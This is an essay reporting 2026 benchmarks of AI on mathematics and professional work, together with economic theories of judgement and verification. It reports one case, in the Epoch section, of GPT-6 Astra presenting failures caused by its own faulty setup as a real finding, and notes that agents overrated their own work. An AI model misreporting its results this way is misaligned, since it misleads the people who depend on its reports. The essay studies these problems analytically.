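The systems behind these results mostly find solutions by trying, checking and trying again. The systems of 2026 differ from the chatbots of 2022 in four ways. Several copies of a model now divide the work, so that one writes a proof, another looks for errors and a third checks the second's work. The model uses ordinary programs for arithmetic and algebra. In training, the reward comes from something that can verify an answer, such as Lean, instead of from people's ratings. Companies also use far more computing power to answer a question, which lets a model work on one problem for hours.

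*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the loop works when the judge is a proof checker. A person or a model first translates the problem into the checker's language. The checker keeps a list of what remains to be proved, and the model reads the list and proposes the next step. If the checker accepts the step, it updates the list. Otherwise it returns an error and the model tries something else. Once the list is empty, the checker verifies the whole proof. The model may make thousands of false starts, but none of them can get into the finished proof.

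In Bloom and Adamczewski's test the model also had a command line, algebra software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Its two official successes took 15 and 16 hours. For two of its later successes, only one of three attempts worked. If each attempt had an independent one-in-three chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, in three attempts and about 98% in ten. Repetition helps only if something can reliably identify the successful attempt, and Lean does that with very little computation.

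More attempts do not always help. Adamczewski and Bloom tried 56 of the unsolved conjectures between two and five times each, and all 172 attempts failed. All the attempts, including the successful ones, cost over $220,000 and produced five solutions, or about $44,000 each. That is cheap for an important open problem, but far more than the dollar or two that a random conjecture costs.

### Stated problems with checkable answers

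People posed every one of these problems. Riemann and Erdős wrote down the two most famous, the First Proof problems came out of mathematicians' own research, and designers decided what counts as winning in the ARC games. Each problem also had an answer that a person or a program could recognise as right. A game ends when the player reaches the goal, Lean accepts a proof or rejects it, and the physics questions had definite results to compare with. The First Proof organisers had no program to check the answers, so they needed 30 experts and a meeting at Harvard to grade 39 solutions.

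Turning a question into a problem of this kind can take judgement. When one of Erdős's questions was vague or came in several versions, Bloom had to pick the version that best captured its spirit before any model could start. In a separate project, an AI agent attempted another Erdős problem, whose answer depends on what he meant by the "density" of a set of numbers. The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third.

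## Why do the same machines still fail at ordinary professional work?

Most professional work has neither a clearly defined question nor a program that can check the answer. Skyline Tree Services, for example, wants an animated advertisement of about a minute that explains how it cares for trees and makes viewers trust it. It supplies only a recording of the voiceover. Many different films would satisfy this brief, and the client would recognise a bad one at once, but no program can check an advertisement the way a proof checker checks a proof.

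The advertisement is one of 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, they collected 550 projects from freelancers on the hiring website Upwork and kept the 240 that were complete and of professional quality. These cover 23 fields, including architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Each project contains the client's brief, the files needed for the work and the product that a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The designers left out physical work, work that involves talking to the client, and work whose results take a long time to appear, such as raising a website's search ranking.

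An agent receives the brief and the files and works alone. Three trained evaluators then compare its product with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that a majority of the evaluators pass. All the evaluators are human because an automated grader passed two to three times as many of the newest models' products as people did.

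When the RLI appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a July 2026 run in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 38 (15.8%), Claude Opus 4.8 passed 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 6.3%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, put Fable 5 at 16.1%, but the center's own page has the lower figure. GPT-5.5 passed only 15 projects, although its Pro version had solved five of the ten unpublished research problems in the second First Proof batch. The July run came before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the best models of late 2026 may well do better.

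Part of the rise came from a better setup. In 2025 an agent could spend up to $30 on a project. In July 2026 the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and each agent had up to 24 hours, a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that reviewed each product as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. If Fable 5 had spent $150 on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950, including the failures, compared with an average of $633 for the professional. The actual cost was lower because many runs stayed under the limit, but a client would also have needed someone to tell the 38 good products from the 202 bad ones.

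### How the projects fail

When the RLI first came out, its evaluators sorted the failures into overlapping types. In 45.6% of failed projects the work was of poor quality, with drawings or models that looked like a child's or an amateur's. In 35.7% something was missing, such as the end of a video. In 17.6% files were corrupt, empty or in the wrong format, and in 14.8% parts of the work were inconsistent, as when a house changed shape between two views. Most of the early successes were in audio editing, logos and advertising images, report writing and data retrieval.

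The failures of July 2026 are subtler. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its stone swapped for one of a different cut. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. Another client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was bare and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety shows three examples of Fable 5's work and judges that no client would accept any of them as finished.

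Animation and jewellery design might be unfair tests of models that learned mostly from text. Epoch AI provides a useful comparison because it tested models on its own work, which is largely writing, data analysis and programming. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the planning of research. Each model received about the same background material as a new employee, as well as its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

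The graders used a rubric, a list of the things they would require of an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every one of the tasks if an employee had submitted it, so the score does not mean that the models could do 65% of the work. They may have met mostly the easier items. For example, they could propose promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

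GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It had to limit how many tokens (words or pieces of words) each model could use, and it set the limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. The conclusion was wrong even if every calculation was correct, and someone who read only the final write-up could easily have believed it. The same model had disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931, but in that work the proof checker Lean would have rejected any step that did not follow.

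Some features of this test make the models look worse than they would in practice. Employees usually get comments on a draft, whereas the models had a single attempt. The test also loses tasks as the models master them. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A score based on the remaining tasks therefore tends to understate how much of Epoch's work has already moved to machines.

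In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong tested these two newer models and four others, and still none met Epoch's standard for employees. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* had advertised "a new standard for professional work", with outputs that match industry standards. Both claims could be true if the industry standard applies to a well-defined document and Epoch's applies to a piece of research.

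### An economist tries to replace himself

Epoch AI's tests grew out of an experiment that its researcher Anson Ho ran on his own job in February 2026 and describes in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). He chose three tasks and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get an agent to complete it.

The hardest task for a person was rebuilding a website that lets visitors experiment with an economic model of automation. The model has more than forty parameters, and Ho thought the job would take someone several days. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, quickly produced a working site, but many of the site's predictions were far from those of the real model, and some features were missing.

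For the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write an article from data that Ho supplied. Its draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey questions the article was about. Ho sent it about forty comments in two rounds. The revisions added graphs and links but also new mistakes, and Ho decided that rewriting the article from scratch would be easier than fixing them.

For the third task, a clerical one, Ho wanted an agent to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes him about two hours. Claude could not copy the whole text and ended up scrolling down the page, reading one screenshot at a time. OpenAI's Atlas browser agent copied the main text but invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

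Ho gave the website and the clerical task a 10% chance of success by the end of 2026, and the article 5%. He expected the chance to reach 50% by late 2027 for the website, by mid-2028 for the clerical task and by about the turn of 2029 for the article. He expects the article to take machines the longest, although he finds it easier than building the website. He does not expect to lose his job as soon as machines can do all three, because he would move on to whatever they still did badly. For example, if Claude wrote better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, the staff would still have to think of good follow-up questions during the conversation.

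### Where the scores are higher

The machines do far better on some other tests of professional work. GDPval, which OpenAI built with the help of hundreds of experts, consists of realistic tasks from jobs across the US economy. Epoch AI reported that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on it and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them. Yet those two models succeeded on only 2.5% and 4.17% of the tasks in the RLI.

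According to Ho, a benchmark has to run quickly and often, so its designers choose clean tasks with a clear end. Programming tests support this. The July 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* describes MirrorCode, a test in which a model can work for weeks to rebuild an existing program from scratch, some with tens of thousands of lines. The best model scored 56%. A job of that size would intimidate most programmers, but the original program defines what the copy must do, so the task doesn't involve working out what a client wants.

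FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, falls between MirrorCode and the RLI. Its graders judge whether a software project's maintainer would accept the model's change. As with the RLI, the standard is whether a demanding professional would accept the work. But the request and the existing code narrow down what a good answer looks like, and the model can run its code to check whether it works. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%, in the comparison Anthropic published in November.

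AI developers also have more reason to train models on programming than on most other work. Ho notes that the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median pay of $133,000, compared with about 350,000 writing jobs that pay around $70,000. By those figures, programmers' total pay is roughly nine times that of writers. It is also much easier to measure whether a program works than whether an article is good, which makes it easier to train models by rewarding successful attempts. Some of the gap between programming and other professions may therefore reflect where companies have put their effort, and it could narrow if they turned to other fields.

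### Missing context

Employees know many things that aren't in any brief, such as which customers complain, what the boss dislikes and why the last attempt failed. Ho thought Claude's article was weaker partly because the model had too little information about his preferences.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) describes 50 simulated tax assignments with 1,789 files, incomplete instructions and conflicting records. In one, a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether she would pay less tax by selling it in October 2026 or in January 2027. An agent correctly answered that she would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit on either date. It did not mention that she must have lived there for two of the five years before the sale, a condition she would stop meeting around the end of August 2027. If the sale fell through and she waited a year, she could lose the tax break.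 Surge AI sells data and testing to AI developers, so it has an interest in showing that models need more of both, but a competent accountant would surely have mentioned the deadline.

The agent already had enough information to work out the deadline, so giving it more would not have fixed this. In other cases, too, models had the context but used it poorly. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a chart too crammed with information to communicate much, while Epoch's designer drew a clean, simple one. The RLI supplies every file the work requires, and the best agent still failed five projects in six. Missing context probably explains many failures inside companies, where much of the relevant knowledge exists only in people's heads, but it cannot be the main reason for the low scores in these tests.

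### Errors that accumulate

A long project can fail because of one bad step. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, each step goes right 98% of the time, and nobody corrects mistakes. The chance that all 50 go right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The table gives this chance for other cases.

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
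| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The calculation also suggests why scores can rise so quickly. If every RLI project consisted of 50 equally difficult steps, a pass rate of 2.5% would mean about 92.9% reliability per step, and 15.8% would mean about 96.4%. Halving the error rate would therefore have raised the pass rate sixfold, and halving it again would raise the pass rate to about 40%. Real projects are messier, because their steps differ in difficulty and one mistake often causes others.

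Correcting mistakes along the way makes a long task much more likely to succeed. If each step is 98% reliable but a check catches and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.2% of steps end in an uncorrected error, and the chance of success over 50 steps rises from 36% to about 90%. Lean provides this kind of check for mathematical proofs, and the critic agent in the RLI has a similar role. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work, and found that it improved the results. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment had no such check, so the faulty token limit, which came early, affected everything after it.

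Accumulated errors cannot explain every failure, however. Poor quality was the most common type of failure in 2025, and a product can look as if a child had drawn it without any particular step having gone wrong. Fable 5.1's cluttered chart, for example, may have contained no error at all.

### Visual and professional software

Architects, animators and sound engineers use specialised programs that they control by looking at a screen and moving a mouse. Models are much better at typing commands than at working this way, and the Center for AI Safety considers computer use still agents' weakest skill. This helps explain GPT-5.5's bathroom picture, since generating an image takes one command, while modelling a room takes hundreds of actions in a 3D program.

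METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, summarises a model by its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. According to Epoch AI, time horizons for tasks that require looking at a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures. A headline horizon of five hours, typical of the start of 2026, would therefore mean a screen-based horizon of three to seven and a half minutes. Both kinds of horizon were doubling about twice a year. At that rate, the screen-based horizon would reach two hours, the length of Ho's clerical task, between early and late 2028, which agrees well with his own guess of mid-2028.

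Models have improved considerably since then. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of tasks that involve several computer programs, taking about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7%, taking about 75 minutes. Mantell and Stewart describe a test in which a model plays the strategy game Slay the Spire and has to click accurately on the screen throughout a long game. Within six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting the best of them won 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

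Difficulty operating software therefore accounts for a shrinking share of the failures. In Epoch's October tests, for example, the models fell short on designing informative experiments and interpreting results, which require little skill with software. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, came to a similar view after using Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. He wrote that the model's remaining gaps no longer come down to simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe.

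One way to deal with such gaps is to wait for a better model. A manager would instead correct a new employee's work and expect the next attempt to be better, which requires the employee to learn on the job.

### Learning from experience

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so an agent can keep a lesson only as text, in its notes or in the record of its work so far. Software condenses that record when it grows too long.

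Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test how well models learn from practice. A model repeatedly plays Earthborne Rangers, a board game obscure enough that its training data probably contain little about it. Players can reach up to 21 objectives. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) presents the first results, from July. The models played up to 30 times, could take notes throughout, and knew that only the last fifth of the games would count. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below an expert's 20 objectives.

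The models kept making the same tactical mistakes. In this game a player who runs into trouble loses cards, and the day ends when the cards run out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round, a player who moves at random loses 3.5, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1. The models also experimented very little. A player can build 32 basic types of deck, and the best may score twice as much as the worst, but the models used a single type in at least half of their practice games.

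By the autumn this had changed. Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch then banned the card. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now states that frontier models do better on average than the median person in its human trial.

A model can score highly by playing well from the start, so Epoch measures learning separately, as the difference between a model's result after ten games and its result after only two. Around the time of the first results, the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, a set of long tasks with feedback, also shows improvement, with agents' learning speed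 doubling about every three months.

Poor learning was thus a convincing explanation in mid-2026 and is a weaker one now. It also cannot explain why a model fails on its first attempt, and Epoch's staff-work tests allow only one. It matters more for whether a model would do better on its second or tenth attempt. With an older model, Ho's forty comments removed some mistakes but introduced others, which was discouraging.

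### Are longer tasks harder?

If errors accumulate, a machine should fail more often at a task that takes a person a week than at one that takes an hour. METR's time horizons rest on this assumption, which holds reasonably well for software. In February 2026, Ho extended METR's trend and expected that by the end of the year models would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person about one working day. MirrorCode, which METR helped to develop, suggests that models can complete tasks that would take a person well over a day when the target is completely specified.

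The RLI does not fit this pattern. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the professionals, the models' pass rates were flat or rose slightly with length. The models could not do some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game by playing it. In a few minutes, they finished some digital art and programming that takes people hours. Mathematics has similar cases, such as the First Proof lattice problem, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved in a single query after the people who posed it had spent months on it.

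The hours a job takes a person may go into work that a machine does instantly. Hours probably track the number of decisions fairly well within software, where the work is all of one kind, but they do not across 23 fields. The RLI result also leaves open whether longer projects are harder within a single field. Suppose a model passes 40% of illustration jobs that take people 20 hours and none of the music transcriptions that take two hours. Longer jobs then look easier when the two fields are combined, even if the model does worse on a 40-hour illustration than on a 20-hour one. A time horizon measured on software therefore gives little idea of how soon machines will manage a floor plan or an advertisement.

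## Is judging an answer harder to automate than producing one?

For the Remote Labor Index, three people had to examine every product to determine whether a machine had done the job. A mathematical proof can be checked by software, without anyone's opinion. Most professional work is more like the work in the Index than like a proof, so as machines produce more of it, people may be left mainly with deciding what to accept. Two teams of economists have built theories around this idea. Both expect answers to become cheap to produce, but they disagree about which part of the deciding will stay with people.

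### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) split every decision under uncertainty into prediction and judgement, by which they mean only valuing the possible outcomes.

Suppose a bottling machine has a 10% chance of failing today, and stopping it for repairs costs 20. If a failure would cost 500, keeping the machine running has an expected cost of 0.1 × 500 = 50, so the manager should stop it. If a failure would cost only 50, the expected cost is 5, so the manager should keep it running. The same 10% prediction leads to different decisions depending on the cost of a failure, and the two choices break even when that cost is 200.

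Better prediction can make judgement less important. If a sensor could predict with certainty whether the machine would fail today, the manager would stop it on the bad days and run it on the others, whether a failure cost 50 or 500. The three economists give the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. If the bank knew whether each payment was fraudulent, it would refuse the fraudulent ones and approve the rest. It has to weigh the cost of a fraud against the cost of turning away an honest customer only when it is unsure.

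More often, though, their model implies that better prediction makes judgement more valuable, because working out what is at stake takes time. A manager preparing for ten kinds of fault has to think through all ten, and will probably give up and follow a safe default. If a program identifies the fault, the manager can think about that one alone. The more situations a program can identify, the more often careful thought is worthwhile. The exception is a person who judges so quickly and well that they would have considered several situations anyway, and so gains less from the program.

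In radiology, a program might report that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Someone still has to decide whether to do a biopsy, which depends on how bad an unnecessary biopsy would be compared with a missed cancer. Agrawal and colleagues left open whether a radiologist is the best person to decide. So even if judgement stays with people, it may move to a different profession.

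In some jobs, good workers stood out mainly because they were better at prediction. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, discuss a study of call centres in which an AI tool raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by 14% on average. Novices and low-skilled workers improved by 34%, while experienced workers hardly improved. The economists argue that skilled workers had been better at predicting which reply would help a customer, and that the tool could now match them at this.

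The 2019 model assumes that only people can judge, much as the 2003 model of routine work assumed that only people could supply non-routine input. The reason given was that an AI could not work out what people value, except in simple experiments in closed settings. That reason is weaker now. A program could estimate the cost of a failure from repair bills and lost orders, or infer it from the manager's past decisions. A manager who always stops the machine at a 10% risk evidently thinks a failure would cost more than 200. It is much harder to infer a value that nobody has settled, such as how much risk of injury a day's output justifies, because there is no earlier answer to learn from.

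### Spotting opportunities

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) later divided judgement into two kinds in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*. Opportunity judgement is the ability to notice that something could be started or improved. Payoff judgement is the ability to know which action to take in a given situation, as when a doctor chooses a treatment after a diagnosis. They treat carrying out the work as a separate skill, called implementation, and assume that computers and AI replace it.

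In their simplest model, a worker improves a design in rounds. In each round the worker spots an opportunity with probability γ and gains M by acting on it. The work ends the first time the worker spots nothing, so the expected total is M × γ/(1 − γ). If M is 1, a worker with γ = 0.5 can expect a total of 1, and a worker with γ = 0.9 can expect 9. If a new tool doubles M, the first worker gains 1 and the second, who is better at spotting opportunities, gains 9.

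Better tools usually make payoff judgement more useful too. The exception is when a tool leads people to put in so much less effort that the work goes wrong more often, which can make good payoff judgement less useful. This might happen with a doctor who stopped examining patients carefully because a program seemed reliable.

The model also implies that better tools can make full automation less attractive, because fully automating a decision requires someone to specify the judgement in advance, and better tools make flexible human judgement more valuable. There is little direct evidence for this, since few studies measure implementation and judgement separately. Agrawal and colleagues cite one exception, from a university debating competition, where an AI tool made weaker debaters clearer, while stronger debaters improved at refutation and rhetoric. They suggest that clarity is a matter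 of implementation, while refutation and rhetoric depend on judgement.

In these calculations the tool does not change γ, which means it never spots an opportunity itself. That assumption is reasonable for a spreadsheet but doubtful for an agent.

### Verification as the human limit

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect agents to acquire both kinds of judgement. They argue that agents can already find opportunities by trying many combinations of existing ideas, and will learn which action suits which situation by simulating the consequences. They expect the human time needed to establish whether an agent did the right thing to remain scarce.

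One argument is that delegation is limited by how much work a person can check. Someone who recognises good work on sight can judge one agent's output, but if a hundred agents are working at once, that person runs out of hours, however good their judgement is.

The three economists compare two costs for each task. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is

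wage × feedback time / experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether a result is good, which may be milliseconds for a syntax error in a program and years for an investment in a new company. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often foresee the result, but experts also charge more. If an expert has twice the experience of a colleague and earns three times as much, the expert's check costs one and a half times as much.

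Tasks that cost little to automate and little to check are safe to hand to agents. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first popular uses of language models, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, produced output that a person could check in seconds. They worry most about tasks that agents can do at low cost but that are too expensive to check. Firms will use agents for these anyway if someone else bears the cost of the errors. There may also be fewer people able to check the work, because machines are taking over the junior jobs where people gain experience, and because experts' corrections can be used to train their replacements.

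The theory has a weakness in its definitions. Once a program can measure a check, such as a test that a piece of software must pass, the paper reclassifies it as execution, so the verification that remains belongs to people by definition. The useful question is how much remains and whether that amount is growing. The paper argues that the gap between what agents can do and what people can check will widen, but its formula for the cost of verifying has no term for computing power. It does allow for tools that help experts see what an agent has done. It is skeptical of the more radical solution of having AI check AI, since a checker that resembles the producer is likely to share its blind spots.

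The two theories overlap more than their terms suggest. Part of verifying a bridge design is working out whether it will hold, which the older theory counts as prediction because it fills in missing information. Deciding how safe the bridge has to be is judgement. Machines are already good at many kinds of prediction, so much of verification could be automated.

### What an imperfect checker does

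If each attempt at a problem succeeds 2% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that 200 attempts all fail is 0.98²⁰⁰, or a little under 2%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 98%. With a perfect checker, the user then receives a successful answer and never sees the failures.

Now suppose that the checker accepts every right answer but also accepts 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 200 attempts, about 4 are right, and the checker accepts those along with about 10 of the 196 wrong ones. Only about 29% of the accepted answers are right. More attempts do not raise this share, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

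The table gives the share of accepted answers that are right for other cases, again assuming that the checker never rejects a right answer.

| Success rate per attempt | Checker accepts 5% of wrong answers | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29% | 67% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

A mediocre checker is good enough for a system that is right half the time, but it is nearly useless for hard problems, where most attempts fail and a long search matters most. This helps explain why machines could settle old conjectures by searching through many attempts, while the same approach achieves much less on jobs where nobody can recognise a good attempt.

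Adding a second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two checkers each independently accept 5% of wrong answers, both accept only 0.25% of them, and the share of right answers in the first row rises from 29% to 89%. If they are copies of the same model and always make the same mistakes, the share stays at 29%. Real checkers presumably fall in between.

### Machines grading machines

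The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human evaluators of the Remote Labor Index with an agent. The agent opened the machine's work and the professional's in suitable software, inspected both as a client might, and decided whether the client would accept the machine's work. The center calibrated the agent on work from four earlier systems, adjusting a single threshold until its acceptance rate matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%. It then gave the agent work from two newer models.

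| | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated grader |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

With 240 projects, these rates mean that the grader accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's products, while people accepted 15. Even if the grader's 43 included all 15, people had rejected about two thirds of what it accepted, so a client who relied on it would mostly receive bad work.

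The agreement on the earlier systems had been misleading. The newer models made products that looked better but were still not acceptable, and a threshold that suited clumsy work let them through. For example, a grader had to open the 3D model and look at its shape to discover that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture did not come from it. Using 3D software is one of the things agents do worst, so the grader shared a weakness with the systems it was grading, and judging this kind of work is not much easier than producing it.

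The automated grader did rank the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It can therefore help developers check whether a new model is better than the last one, but a client can't use it to judge whether a particular floor plan is good enough. The automated grader for OpenAI's GDPval test has a similar but smaller problem. It agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other.

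### Doubling the output of 802 developers

Programming gives a better idea of what happens when people have to check far more work than before. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted). He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

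The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer wrote 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The typical change also nearly doubled in size, so the rise did not come from splitting the work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers whose use of AI had not changed, and estimated that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09, so AI may not explain all of the rise.

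The company's total pull requests more than tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is what we would expect if the verification argument is right. Careful human checking stayed nearly constant while the work to check multiplied, and the company left the rest to software or silent approval.

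The evidence does not support another implication of the verification argument, that more bad code should get through when humans review less. The share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. If human reviewers had been the main protection against bad code, both measures should have risen at least a little when humans stopped reviewing a further fifth of all changes. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught the same errors, or many of the earlier human reviews had caught very little.

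A longer study might still find damage. Counting reversals misses defects that nobody has noticed and code that works now but will be hard to change in three years. The argument of Catalini et al. implies that the harm from poor checking should appear late, because it takes so long to find out how good the code is in these respects. He et al. conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on it, so its gains are probably larger than most firms would see.

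*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (November 2026) finds that teams seem to adopt AI review because they have too many changes to deal with, and that they still struggle with the volume afterwards. Of the developers surveyed, 79% use AI to understand a change or guide their review, which saves some work, but 89% also check whether the AI's comments are valid, which adds some.

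Human review has declined in open-source AI projects as well, though less evenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for most of it. In the group with the least review, the share of changes reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

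### Forecasting

Forecasting world events takes judgement in the everyday sense. Nobody can write down rules for predicting whether a ceasefire will hold or a government will fall, and a good forecaster has to weigh scattered and conflicting evidence. Until recently, people were much better at this than machines.

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, runs a contest called the Metaculus Cup that is open to both people and AI systems. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, the first time an AI had won. Metaculus also compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) puts the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had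 led by 20 points.

The economists would class all of this as prediction, so it is consistent with the older theory, in which prediction becomes cheap. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that verification must stay with people. Checking is expensive for tasks with slow feedback because only an experienced person can foresee the outcome. A program that forecasts as well as professionals could do part of that work, for example by estimating how likely a proposed drug trial is to succeed.

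But contest questions are worded to have a definite answer, usually within months, so the organisers can score thousands of forecasts against what happened. Most decisions lack these features. A company that reorganises its sales department, for example, never finds out how the year would have gone otherwise. A forecaster's record on elections is therefore weak evidence about its advice on the reorganisation, and there may be no better record to consult.

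### From a proof to a theory

Proof checkers can automate one part of judging mathematics, whether a proof is correct, but Tao argues that correctness is only one of the things mathematicians want. He considers what would go wrong if people literally pursued the goal of solving as many open problems as possible. They would produce many false proofs, so the goal has to include verification. They would then produce correct proofs that nobody understands, so it has to include clear exposition. Other mathematicians must also accept a result and build on it, which happens through refereeing and publication. Finally, the result has to enter the standard theory of its field, a stage he calls canonicalisation.

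He expects machines to speed up these five stages unequally, with results piling up in front of each slower one. Some signs of this had appeared by August. Websites that collect mathematical problems, such as Bloom's, held dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert had yet offered to check and vouch for. In several cases, the people who submitted the proof said they were not qualified to do so.

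Exposition is harder than it looks, because a text can be too smooth. When a mathematician finds a step difficult, the written proof usually shows it, perhaps in an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. Readers can see from these signs where to slow down, and Tao regards them as one of the main ways people in a field pass on tacit knowledge. A machine may remove them when it polishes the text.

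He thinks canonicalisation will resist automation most. It means restating a result in its natural generality, finding "its right proof rather than its first proof", connecting it to neighbouring results and teaching it to students. He thinks this will resist because it requires mathematicians to reach broad agreement by deliberation. Better models would not remove that requirement, since even if a machine wrote the ideal textbook, its readers would still have to adopt it.

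The Riemann proof tested the earlier stages within days. Lean had confirmed that the proof was correct, but the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists what people did next, nearly always with AI. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof's 17 million lines of code in about 300,000 and added a reading guide. Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, directed Claude, Codex and Gemini as they wrote a 265-page explanation, and then published a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola, of Arizona State University, had Claude draft a 73-page account that identifies the steps still taken on trust.

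Machines drafted readable explanations much sooner than someone worried about exposition would have expected. But a person directed each of these projects, so they count as assistance rather than automation. The steps taken on trust also show that a readable account can exist before anyone fully understands the proof.

Alessandro Masullo had announced his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 940 pages long and written without AI. In the same weeks, about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean in a public project. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument assumes a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. McBurnett doubts that any journal could have checked the work as quickly or as thoroughly. That seems right, since a journal would have had two or three unpaid referees for 940 pages.

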